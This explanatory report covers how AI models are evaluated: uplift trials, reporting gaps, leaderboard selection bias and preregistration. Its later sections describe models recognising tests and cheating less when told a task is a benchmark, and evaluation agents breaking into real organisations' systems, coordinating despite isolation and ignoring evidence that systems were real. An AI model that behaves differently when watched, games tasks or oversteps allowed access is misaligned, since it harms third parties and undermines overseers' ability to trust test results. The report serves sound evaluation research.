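In 1946 Britain had too little streptomycin for everyone, so patients in the control group lost little by taking part. But programmers who join a trial have to give up a tool they already use. They are more like the confident doctors who refused to leave a patient's treatment to chance, although the programmers' confidence may be justified. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that recent models probably speed programmers up considerably, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

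METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, which might persuade more people to work without AI. It could also randomize people instead of tasks. That would stop participants from holding back tasks they don't want to do without AI, but even more people might refuse to join.

A survey is easier to run than a trial, but it relies on the kind of impression that the first trial found to be wrong. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. The increase may be real, but its size is doubtful.

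### Medical advice from chatbots

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, February 2026) measured how much performance is lost when an ordinary person asks a model for medical help. The study randomly assigned 1,298 people in Britain to use one of three AI models or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. Each person read about a patient, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, then named conditions that might explain the symptoms and decided what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

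Given the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often and named a relevant condition significantly more often.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73% of their conversations with users, partly because users left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Even when a model suggested a correct condition, users often didn't include it in their answers, partly because only about a third of the models' suggestions were correct and users had no good way to tell which.

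Small differences in wording could also change a model's advice. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages. A model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The researchers checked whether tests without human participants could have predicted these failures. They gave the models medical exam questions on the same topics, but the scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models' help. They also replaced the human users with AI models playing patients. The simulated patients did better than real people, and the two groups' results were only weakly related.

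This is strong evidence that a chatbot's medical exam score is a poor predictor of whether it will help the public. But the participants were imagining an illness, and someone with a real headache might describe it more fully. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3, were also old by the time the study appeared. A newer model might ask better questions, but researchers would have to test it with people to find out.

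### Math lessons with an AI tutor

AI did help in a trial in Sierra Leone. In Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 48 math classes, with 1,763 students, to about eight weeks of normal lessons or lessons that used Google's AI tutor about half the time. Students worked in pairs on lessons that their teachers had prepared. Test scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations more in classes with the tutor, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. Google equates this with more than a year of typical progress in poorer countries. However, the 95% interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true benefit could be very small.

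Google has a stake in the result because it sells the product, but it registered the trial and hired another organization to write the tests and score them without knowing which classes had the tutor. Teachers in both groups got the same training, so that can't explain the difference. But the classes with the tutor also had devices, worked in pairs and followed a new lesson structure, and the trial can't separate the effect of the AI from the effects of these changes.

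The benefit may depend on how schools use a tutor. Google notes that when a new educational tool is optional, often only about 5% of people use it. In Sierra Leone, teachers built the tutor into lessons, and 69% of students in those classes used it for at least 12 hours. The tutor was also set up to ask guiding questions, and it gave direct solutions in only 2% of its messages. Students who can ignore a tutor, or get it to do their work, might learn less, but this trial did not test either possibility.

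Averages also hid differences between students. In Sierra Leone, students who were already good at math gained the most. Google estimates a benefit of about 0.45 standard deviations for a student one standard deviation above average, but only 0.06 for a student equally far below. Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, acknowledges this disparity and says that Google is running more trials in other countries, which could show whether the benefit depends on the setting.

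### Standards for uplift studies

Researchers who run uplift studies have only recently begun to agree on how to run them. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had worked on such studies of language models. The interviewees discussed 16 studies, all but one of them randomized trials that compared people with and without AI. Half the studies had 110 or fewer participants. Three would probably never be published, for commercial or security reasons.

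A trial measures how well people use AI now, but a safety decision may depend on how well they will use the same model after years of practice. One interviewee complained that people confuse the two. Other difficulties include models that change during a study, participants with very different experience of AI, and control groups that can easily get AI elsewhere. The interviewees suggested keeping fixed versions of models for research, agreeing on what control groups may use, and sharing standard tasks. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so the survey may miss problems that companies face.

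*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes 33 guidelines based on five principles. Four of the principles concern whether a trial measures the right thing, whether AI caused the difference in outcomes, whether the result applies elsewhere and whether the statistics support the conclusion. The fifth is that researchers should publish enough detail for others to check and repeat the work. Existing medical checklists are not enough for AI trials, partly because they were designed for treatments that stay the same throughout a trial.

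The guidelines also suggest wording for what a trial does and doesn't support under each principle. For the Active Site trial, a supported claim might be that access to mid-2025 models did not raise the share of beginners who completed three laboratory tasks in eight weeks by more than about seven percentage points. "AI does not help people make viruses" would go too far, because the trial did not test experts, later models or longer periods.

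The guidelines recommend fixing the model version, but both Active Site and Google let participants switch to new models. Google did so because a real class would use the latest version. Fixing the version makes clear which model caused the result, but companies may have replaced that model by the time the study is published.

For new claims about cause and effect, the guidelines also lower the usual threshold for statistical significance from 5% to 0.5%. The Sierra Leone result, with a p-value of 2.9%, would not meet this threshold, and neither would METR's first programmer trial. The medical advice study's finding that the control group was better at naming conditions would meet it.

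A stricter significance threshold reduces false alarms, but it makes a real effect easier to miss unless researchers recruit roughly 60 to 70% more people. That tradeoff may be reasonable when testing whether a tutor works, but it is less so in a trial of dangerous abilities, where missing a real effect could be the worse mistake. Such trials may do better to report the largest effect their data can't rule out.

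### Should there be a trial every six months?

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million. METR compares this with an estimated $0.4 million for the virology benchmark and $2.9 million for another biology benchmark. Finding skilled staff was harder than finding money, since four people had to work on the trial for more than a year. By contrast, a company may have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

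One of the trial's organizers therefore proposed in the same METR post that companies keep running benchmarks before each release and that researchers run large trials about twice a year to check what the benchmark results mean. AI companies could share the cost, or government institutes could run the trials. Several models could share a control group, so testing another model would be relatively cheap.

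The proposal works only if a company can respond after a release. It can tighten the safeguards on a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall a model that anyone can download. The risk during the months before the next trial must also be acceptable.

The results would still come late. Nearly eight months passed between the first session of the Active Site trial and its publication. At that pace, each trial would start before researchers had published the previous one. Later trials should be quicker because the tasks and procedures already exist. Researchers could also enroll new participants continuously as companies release new models. Even a late result is useful because it can correct how people interpret the next benchmark score.

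Statistical power is a harder problem. If only about 6% of participants succeed, a trial with 150 people will usually fail to detect a doubling of that rate, and so will each repeat of it. Researchers could pool several trials, as medical researchers do, if the tasks and control groups stayed the same. They could also give more weight to intermediate steps, which more people complete. But those steps are surrogates for finishing the task, and people who get further with AI may still fail to finish.

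Keeping control groups free of AI may also become difficult. Active Site had to block AI summaries in search engines, and four of the 76 people in its control group still admitted to occasionally using AI to study. As AI becomes part of ordinary software, researchers will learn less from a group with no AI about what people could do without the AI being tested.

One trial also can't show how much more help beginners get from models with higher benchmark scores. That would take several trials with models of different ability, and a benchmark on which models can still improve. On the virology benchmark, o3 had already outperformed nearly all the experts.

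Regular trials could still improve decisions. Forecasters told Parry and colleagues that their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak would rise from 0.3% to 0.7% if 25% of beginners succeeded with AI and 5% without it. After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters expected only 7% of people with AI to succeed in a 2026 repeat. A new trial could test that prediction.

A trial with beginners would still leave out teams of experts, who may get more from AI because they know what to ask. Experts are harder to recruit, and judging a new design is harder than checking whether someone has followed an established procedure. In its post, METR recommends piloting such trials now. It also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they need them, because good safeguards can take months to develop.

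## Are AI evaluation results reported fully?

Large trials of AI are rare, so people who want to know what a new model can do mostly rely on the test scores its developer publishes. These usually appear in a document called a model report or system card, which often leaves out details readers need to judge the scores.

### What does a reader need to know?

Suppose a company reports that its model scored 40% on a test of dangerous laboratory skills. Readers need to know exactly which version the company tested and whether its safeguards were on. If the safeguards made the model refuse 30 of 100 questions, it would get no credit for them, even if it could have answered them correctly. Anyone who got around the safeguards would have a more capable model than the score suggests.

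The score also depends on the model's tools and on how many attempts it got. A model with a 20% chance of solving each problem on each attempt will solve about 20% of the problems with one attempt at each, and about 89% with ten attempts if any success counts.

Reports should also state how they count failed runs. If 100 runs produce 40 successes, 40 wrong answers and 20 crashes, the company can report 40% or, by leaving out the crashes, 50%. Readers need the number of questions to judge how much of the score could be luck. They also need human scores for comparison, because a score of 40% is more worrying if experts score 20% than if they score 80%. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that evaluators who adjust their prompts or grading during an evaluation should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

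Meta's Llama 4 shows why the version matters. In April 2025 Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes, said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the version on the leaderboard to appeal to people. Arena also said it would add the version that people could download. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the statement.

### The STREAM standard

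*STREAM (ChemBio)* sets out a reporting standard for benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone misuse chemicals or biological agents. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed the standard with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Like CONSORT in medicine, it covers how evaluators report a test, not how well they run it. It has 28 criteria in six categories, but at most 23 apply to any one test because some depend on how the test was graded.

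| Category | Examples of what a report should include |
|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | A sample question, and the results that would rule a dangerous ability in or out |
| Test and grading | The number of questions, and whether anyone checked an automatic grader |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards in force and the prompting methods |
| Performance | The average score, its uncertainty and the number of runs |
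| Comparison | How well people did, and who they were |
| Interpretation | What evidence would prove the conclusion wrong, and how long staff had to study the results before release |

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19.

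The companies could improve by copying one another. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, and eight of those were fully met by at least one. No report met the other seven, even partly. For example, none included a sample question, a full account of elicitation or a description of the evidence that would change its conclusion.

All three authors had helped write STREAM, and their grading required judgment, although they let the companies object to the grades before finalizing them. The companies had published their reports before STREAM existed. But Reed and colleagues chose these reports partly because they were unusually detailed, so a typical report from that time would probably have scored lower.

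The missing details could change what a reader concluded. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested no progress. It used a format in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, recommends a harder format in which the model must find every correct answer, and in that format o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI stated which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only later, but readers had no warning that the easier format might hide a difference.

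Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with older Gemini models, but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores, Gemini was ahead on three of six tests and roughly level on the other three. One of these comparisons is biased in Gemini's favor, because the experts took the harder version of the virology test. Anthropic described a private 33-question test of bioweapons knowledge without giving a sample question, so readers couldn't tell whether it required planning or only recall.

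### Who ran the test, and could anyone repeat it?

A report can describe a test well but omit who chose and paid the testers. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that reports include this information, along with the testers' expertise, access to the model, time and budget, and whether anyone independent reviewed their work.

One study scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025, giving 0 for no information on a topic, 1 for a little and 2 for a full account. The reports averaged 1.25 on what the testers evaluated and 1.15 on how they did it, but only 0.35 on access and resources and 0.15 on how the testers were chosen and paid. Seventeen reports gave no information on this last topic, including all seven from third-party evaluators. Readers most need that information to judge third-party evaluators' independence, because a company testing its own model has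 an obvious interest in the results.

*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, June 2026) shows how common such gaps are across the field. It combines data from leaderboards, company reports and public databases on 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results.

| What they measured | Finding |
|---|---|
| Results missing at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test | 96.5% |
| Combinations of model and benchmark reported by only one party | 98.2% |
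| Share of the recommended documentation available for the median benchmark | 10.7% |
| Benchmarks with a link to a plan registered in advance | 0.0% |

The settings most often missing were the maximum answer length and the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary. At least 89% of results lacked both. In 180 cases where developers and outsiders had both reported results for the same model and benchmark, developers supplied none of the basic settings and outsiders supplied 17% of them.

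Ghosh and colleagues also found 181 cases in which several organizations had reported the same measure for the same model. In 94 of them (52%), the scores differed by more than 5%. Some of these differences could be due to chance, because the 5% threshold doesn't account for the size of the test. The database may also miss settings that evaluators published in places its software didn't search, so reporting may be more complete than it appears.

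University researchers leave out basic facts too. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine and law. Only 18.4% of the full texts checked stated when the test took place. Among those on models that can reason at length before answering, 21.2% stated whether this feature was on. Yet about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. Someone could read that AI fails at diagnosis when the researchers had tested one cheap, outdated model.

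Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist to fix incomplete reporting of AI evaluations. They want journals to enforce it, which matters because unenforced checklists did little to improve reporting in medicine.

### Publishing only the best result

Even a complete account of one test can mislead if the company ran ten and published the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen on Chatbot Arena. Users of the site ask two anonymous models the same question and vote for the better answer, and the site uses the votes to rate each model. Companies could also test unreleased models there under false names, and didn't have to publish the results. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions that Meta tested in the period before it released Llama 4.

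Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions of a model and publishes only the highest score. Each score is the true rating plus a random error, because a different set of voters would have given a somewhat different result. The chance that all ten scores fall below the true rating is 1 in 1,024, so the published score is almost certainly too high. If the errors follow a bell curve, it will be too high by an average of 1.54 standard deviations of the error. The table shows how this excess grows with the number of versions.

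| Equally good versions tested | Average inflation in standard deviations | Inflation if the standard deviation is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 |

An error of ten points is realistic. Singh and colleagues secretly submitted two identical copies of a model and got scores of 1069 and 1052, each with a margin of error of about 20 points (two standard deviations). Four other models ranked between the two copies.

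Arena replied that the margins overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. Arena is right, but a company that publishes only its higher score takes advantage of that noise. Arena put the inflation at about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes. This fits the table if the standard deviation is about five points, so the two sides disagree mainly about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues' simulation suggested a much larger effect, but their paper gives inconsistent figures, about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena also objected that the simulation's spread of scores was arbitrary.

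If the versions differ in quality, part of the gain from choosing the best is real. Arena argued that helping companies find their best model is good. Several of the critics worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began their study after noticing that Arena showed Cohere's model to users less often than competing models.

Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets companies test several unreleased versions and get the results privately. After a release, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. Because these votes played no part in choosing the version, they remove the inflation caused by picking a high scorer, whereas an ordinary benchmark has no new votes to correct a lucky score.

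The new votes don't show how many other versions the company tried or how badly they did. Willison complained that Arena's first reply skipped this point, even though the unpublished scores would help outsiders judge how well a company is doing. Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score permanently. Arena already does something similar for models on the market. Once it starts testing one, it won't stop the test, and it publishes the score whatever the result.

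### Does anything like registration exist?

AI companies seem to have no public registry for listing tests of their models before running them, as medicine has for clinical trials. According to *Reproducibility* (2025), the places where AI researchers publish don't require registration either.

Some researchers register their tests voluntarily, as Active Site did with its biology trial. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a method that researchers tried on 14 models and then registered in March 2026, along with rules for which future models would count. They then tested six models released after that date. They couldn't have adjusted the method to suit those models, because nobody outside the companies had access to them when it was registered.

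*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) locked its prompts, pass marks and grading programs in a file before collecting any data. It also recorded the file's digital fingerprint, a string of characters that changes if anyone edits the file.

A locked file shows that researchers didn't change their plan after seeing the results, but it doesn't show how many other plans they made. A company could lock ten files, run ten tests and reveal only the file for the test with the best result. To prevent this, the company would have to list every test publicly before running it.

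*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, is the most detailed proposal for registering AI evaluations. Under its six-phase protocol, evaluators set their goals, design the test, write a plan and submit it to a repository that records the date. They then collect and analyze the data, and publish or file a final report that explains every departure from the plan. They can keep the plan private or show it only to a trusted reviewer, so the protocol does not by itself stop companies from hiding bad results.

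Carro and colleagues point out that recent system cards don't indicate whether the company ran benchmarks that it didn't report. They demonstrate their protocol on five existing studies and one hypothetical case, so these cases don't show whether the protocol would work for a company about to release a model.

A company may test a model hundreds of times while building it, and registering every test would be impractical. Carro and colleagues suggest that companies specify in advance which tests will guide development and which they will run only on the final model. A registry could then cover just the final tests.

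The plan for a safety test should also state how rare a failure the test could detect. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proposes that evaluators register this limit, along with the kinds of harm they will look for and what results would affect the decision to release. If testers make 300 independent attempts to get a harmful answer and all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%. A company that had stated this limit beforehand would find it harder to present the result as proof of safety.

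Researchers do register trials when AI is part of medical care. *Development Pipeline and Geographic Representation of Trials* (Serra-Burriel, Locher and Vokinger, 2023) used trial registrations from 2010 to 2023 to study which medical devices with AI might soon reach the market. The journal *NEJM AI* won't consider unregistered trials of AI in medical care if they began enrolling patients after January 1, 2025, according to Duke AI Health's *Friday Roundup* (2024). The rule covers only trials with patients, so it doesn't require a company to register a test that gives a model a medical exam.

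Several AI databases sound like trial registries but serve a different purpose. The Inspect Evals register lists tests that people can download and run (*About the Register*). Every Eval Ever (Batzner, Nelaturu and Stachura, 2026) collects results for more than 22,000 models, but only after somebody has published them. A small project called *PRML* is developing a public registry of claims that evaluators commit to in advance, but in 2026 it was still seeking money to finish its technical standard.

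### What do companies have reason to hide?

Companies have good reasons to keep some details secret. A test question about making a weapon could help someone make one, and so could a description of how testers got around a model's safeguards. Publishing a test's questions also risks contamination, because later models may be trained on them. And companies don't want to give competitors their prompting methods or details of unreleased products.

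These reasons don't explain most of the omissions. Publishing the number of questions, the margin of error or the experts' average score would not help anyone build a weapon. Haste more likely explains such gaps, since McCaslin and colleagues note that companies write their reports on tight commercial schedules. STREAM therefore comes with a three-page template.

McCaslin and colleagues recommend confidential review of sensitive details. The company would give the details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that body in its report. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department, similarly suggests giving the public enough to understand the result, showing trusted bodies sensitive material under controls, and telling developers about the weaknesses they need to fix.

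A company can avoid spoiling a test by publishing one sample question and keeping the rest secret. If the sample is dangerous, the company can black out part of it, as OpenAI has done. ISED wants evaluators to withhold a large share of the questions, because developers could use published questions to generate similar training material.

Technology may help protect trade secrets during AI evaluations. ExecutiveGov's *NIST's CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations* describes software that lets researchers analyze private data without seeing or copying it. NIST announced in March 2026 that it would work with the software's developer, OpenMined, on evaluation methods that suit both companies and researchers. But researchers who can't see the data may find it hard to tell whether a company has left some out.

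Shared results may also go unchecked. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rated Anthropic's safety policy 90% for sharing evaluation results but 50% for having outsiders repeat the tests, because the policy did not require this.

Confidential review has a similar weakness if the company decides what to submit. Researchers could expose the missing antidepressant trials because the FDA had a list of them. A reviewer who sees only the tests in a model report can check whether the company described them accurately, but can't tell whether it left out others that went badly.

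## What makes an AI model harder to test than a drug?

Even if a company reported every test it ran on an AI model, readers would learn less about the model than they usually learn about a drug from its trials. Unlike a drug, an AI model changes over time, has no stated use and can notice that it is being tested. However, evaluators can do some things with a model that no doctor can do with a patient.

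### A product that keeps changing

Patients who take the same drug receive the same molecule, so researchers can pool results from thousands of people. Carpenter and Ezell point out that pooling is harder with AI, because developers and customers can alter a model after testing. Fine-tuning a model (training it further on new examples) or connecting it to tools can change how it behaves. If someone then reports a dangerous failure, a regulator has to work out which other versions might share it.

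New versions also arrive quickly. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, version 5.1 in September and version 5.2 on November 9. METR (2026) assessed a pre-release snapshot of 5.2, and its observations date from September 23, almost seven weeks before customers got the model.

Even one product can contain two models. When people ask Claude Fable 5 about certain risky topics, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says this happens in under 5% of sessions on average. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, independent testers had to choose between measuring Fable 5 alone and measuring the product as customers get it, with its refusals and substitutions. Both scores are useful, but they aren't comparable.

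The best answer so far is to treat every change as a new product and test it against the old one. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues recommend this in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) for AI models that grade the work of other medical AI. They want teams to fix and report the whole configuration, including prompts and tools, and to count a supplier's update as a new version even if the product keeps its name. They cite an audit of AI note-taking systems that shows how much a small change can matter. Changing only the grader's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

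After each update, a team should compare the old and new systems on cases that nobody used in development. It can also rerun a saved set of past failures. But the supply of unused cases shrinks, because once a team revises its system in response to the results, it can no longer treat those cases as independent.

A model's performance can also fall because its patients or users change. *Déjà vu in healthcare AI* (Wong, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes AAPHelp, an early program from the University of Leeds that estimated the likely causes of abdominal pain. At one Scottish center, its accuracy fell from 78% to 55% over 15 years, while the average for resident doctors stayed stable. One of the original researchers recalls that doctors gradually stopped using the program for obvious cases, so the cases it still handled may have been the hardest ones. A single test, however careful, would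 not reveal this kind of decline.

### Countless uses

Researchers know a drug's intended use and where to look for most of the harm it might do. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, so there are standard ways to measure liver damage. But people use a general AI model for everything from wedding speeches to company software, and testers can only look for failures they have thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with bank stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

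Anthropic had a similar experience in 2026, when its models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release tests had not revealed this risk. The company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It has since added one, but thinks other gaps are likely.

Evaluators can respond by making narrower claims. They can test a model thoroughly for one use, such as summarizing medical notes, and the company can restrict it to that use, just as airlines fly planes only in the conditions they were designed for. This gives up much of a general model's value, and a company can't enforce the restriction on a model that anyone can download. Even a narrow claim may not hold everywhere. AAPHelp had only one use, yet its accuracy dropped significantly when doctors tried it in Copenhagen.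 The accuracy of later versions, which used data from patients in several countries, varied much less between sites.

### The worst case instead of the average

A drug trial estimates an average effect, and a drug can be worth approving even if it fails in some patients. Many safety evaluations instead estimate what a model could do for its most determined user. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts on average, someone who asks once will almost certainly not get it. But an attacker who automates the request has a 63% chance of getting it within 1,000 attempts and 95% within 3,000.

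One success proves that a model can do something, but a failure may only mean that the testers used weak elicitation or unsuitable tasks. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks in June 2026 to quickly find an upper limit on the model's abilities, but the tasks weren't hard enough. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on trends in earlier models and information from Anthropic.

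Testers can learn more from a model's failure at a task if they give the model more help than an attacker could, such as extra attempts, better tools and no safeguards. If it still fails, an attacker probably can't get it to do the task either. But someone may find a better method after the release, so the conclusion is never final.

### How many tests rule out a rare failure?

Testers who run n independent tests without seeing a failure can calculate how high the true failure rate might still be. If the rate is p, the chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

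(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n.

| Tests without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million |

Drug trials can also miss rare failures, but an AI model that has 100 million conversations a day and fails in one of every million would fail 100 times a day.

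Three million short questions may be affordable, since at one cent each they would cost $30,000. But the runs in which Anthropic's models broke into outside systems took roughly 10 to 34 hours each, and three million ten-hour runs would take a single copy of the model more than 3,400 years.

Testers need far fewer tests if they know where failures occur. Suppose a model fails only in one kind of situation, which makes up one conversation in 10,000. If testers create that situation 300 times and see no failure, the failure rate there is at most about 1%, so the overall rate is at most about one in a million. Establishing the same limit by sampling ordinary conversations would take about three million tests. This works only if the model doesn't fail anywhere else, and the 2026 incidents show how easily such an assumption can be wrong.

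### Models that recognize tests

The calculation also assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize when it is being tested, makes this doubtful. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models records of 746 conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgment 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google outscored that company's older ones.

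A model that can recognize a test when asked may not consider the possibility otherwise, so Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on how well models recognize tests unprompted. That limit holds only if the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked.

Some models write that they think they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of such statements rose from 20% to 80% during training. But a model may detect a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined the internal activity of six openly available models and found in each a pattern that distinguished tests from real conversations fairly well, with a score above 0.7 on the same scale. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness. The pattern may partly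 reflect differences in wording between test questions and ordinary chat, so it doesn't prove that the models had concluded they were being tested.

Awareness of being tested matters if it changes what a model does. A model might behave well because someone is watching, or badly because it thinks its actions have no real consequences. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two models on a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior.

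| | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model looks 46 percentage points more honest than the older one with the line, and 23 points more honest without it. The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls the result very tentative. But it is a controlled comparison, and few developers seem to publish anything like it.

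Anthropic publishes how often a model's internal activity shows signs that the model treated an audit as a test and that this shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about how the model's behavior changed, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell whether the audits make the model look safer than it is.

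One way to find out how a model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test is to suppress its awareness of being tested. Anthropic tried this with Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, by damping internal patterns linked to tests and monitoring. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the results, reports that the model then cooperated more with misuse, while its tendency to deceive or seek power changed little. This suggests that ordinary tests had somewhat overstated its resistance to misuse, although the damping may also have had other effects.

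Evaluators sometimes give up on a test altogether. Anthropic didn't report full results from scenarios that tempted Claude Haiku 4.5 to commit crimes such as blackmail. It explained that the model had said it was being tested so often that it didn't trust the results to represent real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025). Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess another leading model for the same reason. Withholding doubtful results is better than presenting them as reassurance, but it leaves everyone with less evidence.

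### How far does the comparison with blinding go?

Patients also react to being in a trial. They may take their pills more carefully than usual, or report feeling better to please the doctor. Blinded patients still know they are in a trial, but they don't know which treatment they got. If the attention alone improves everyone's score by 5 points and the drug adds 10, treated patients improve by 15 points and controls by 5, so the difference is still 10.

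A safety evaluation usually has no control group whose results evaluators can subtract. If a model misbehaves in 20% of real cases but only 5% of tests, they will report 5%. Comparing two models doesn't solve the problem if one is better at recognizing tests, as the two versions of Fable show.

The comparison with blinding also fails because knowing about a trial can't stop a drug from damaging a patient's liver, while a model that recognizes a test of its tendencies can change the behavior that evaluators are measuring.

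Unlike doctors, evaluators don't need their subject's informed consent, so they can try to hide the test completely. One approach, which Li and colleagues attribute to Williams and colleagues (2025), takes a real conversation, removes the last reply and has the new model write another. This should look much more natural than an invented scenario, but Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model's style still affected whether models judged the conversation to be a test.

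### Tests that caused harm

Making tests more realistic can be dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Roughly 700 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to coordinate, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). In August, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that their main motive seemed to be learning how the scoring worked rather than stealing the answers, which would mean the evaluation itself gave them a reason to attack.

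The news prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems. The company disclosed a fourth case on September 9. It had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

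In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. By September it had instead concluded that the models had disregarded evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. This reverses the usual worry about evaluation awareness, because the models did real damage while claiming to be in a test.

In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a security exercise. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

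Drug trials can also do harm, but mainly to participants who have accepted the risk. The organizations that Claude broke into had not agreed to any risk, and the two that Anthropic had reached by July 30 hadn't noticed the break-ins. Evaluators can reduce the danger by sealing off the test environment, watching runs as they happen and telling the model which systems are off limits. The UK institute no longer allows internet access by default. But a sealed environment is less realistic, so models may recognize it as a test more easily, and nobody has found a way to avoid this tradeoff.

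### What is easier about testing a model?

Evaluators can start identical copies of a model from the same point and change one thing, whereas a patient can't both take a drug and go without it over the same weeks. Anthropic did this with the July incidents, restarting the runs at chosen moments with altered evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 became much less likely to continue an attack when Anthropic added clues that it was unauthorized. Mythos 5 stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

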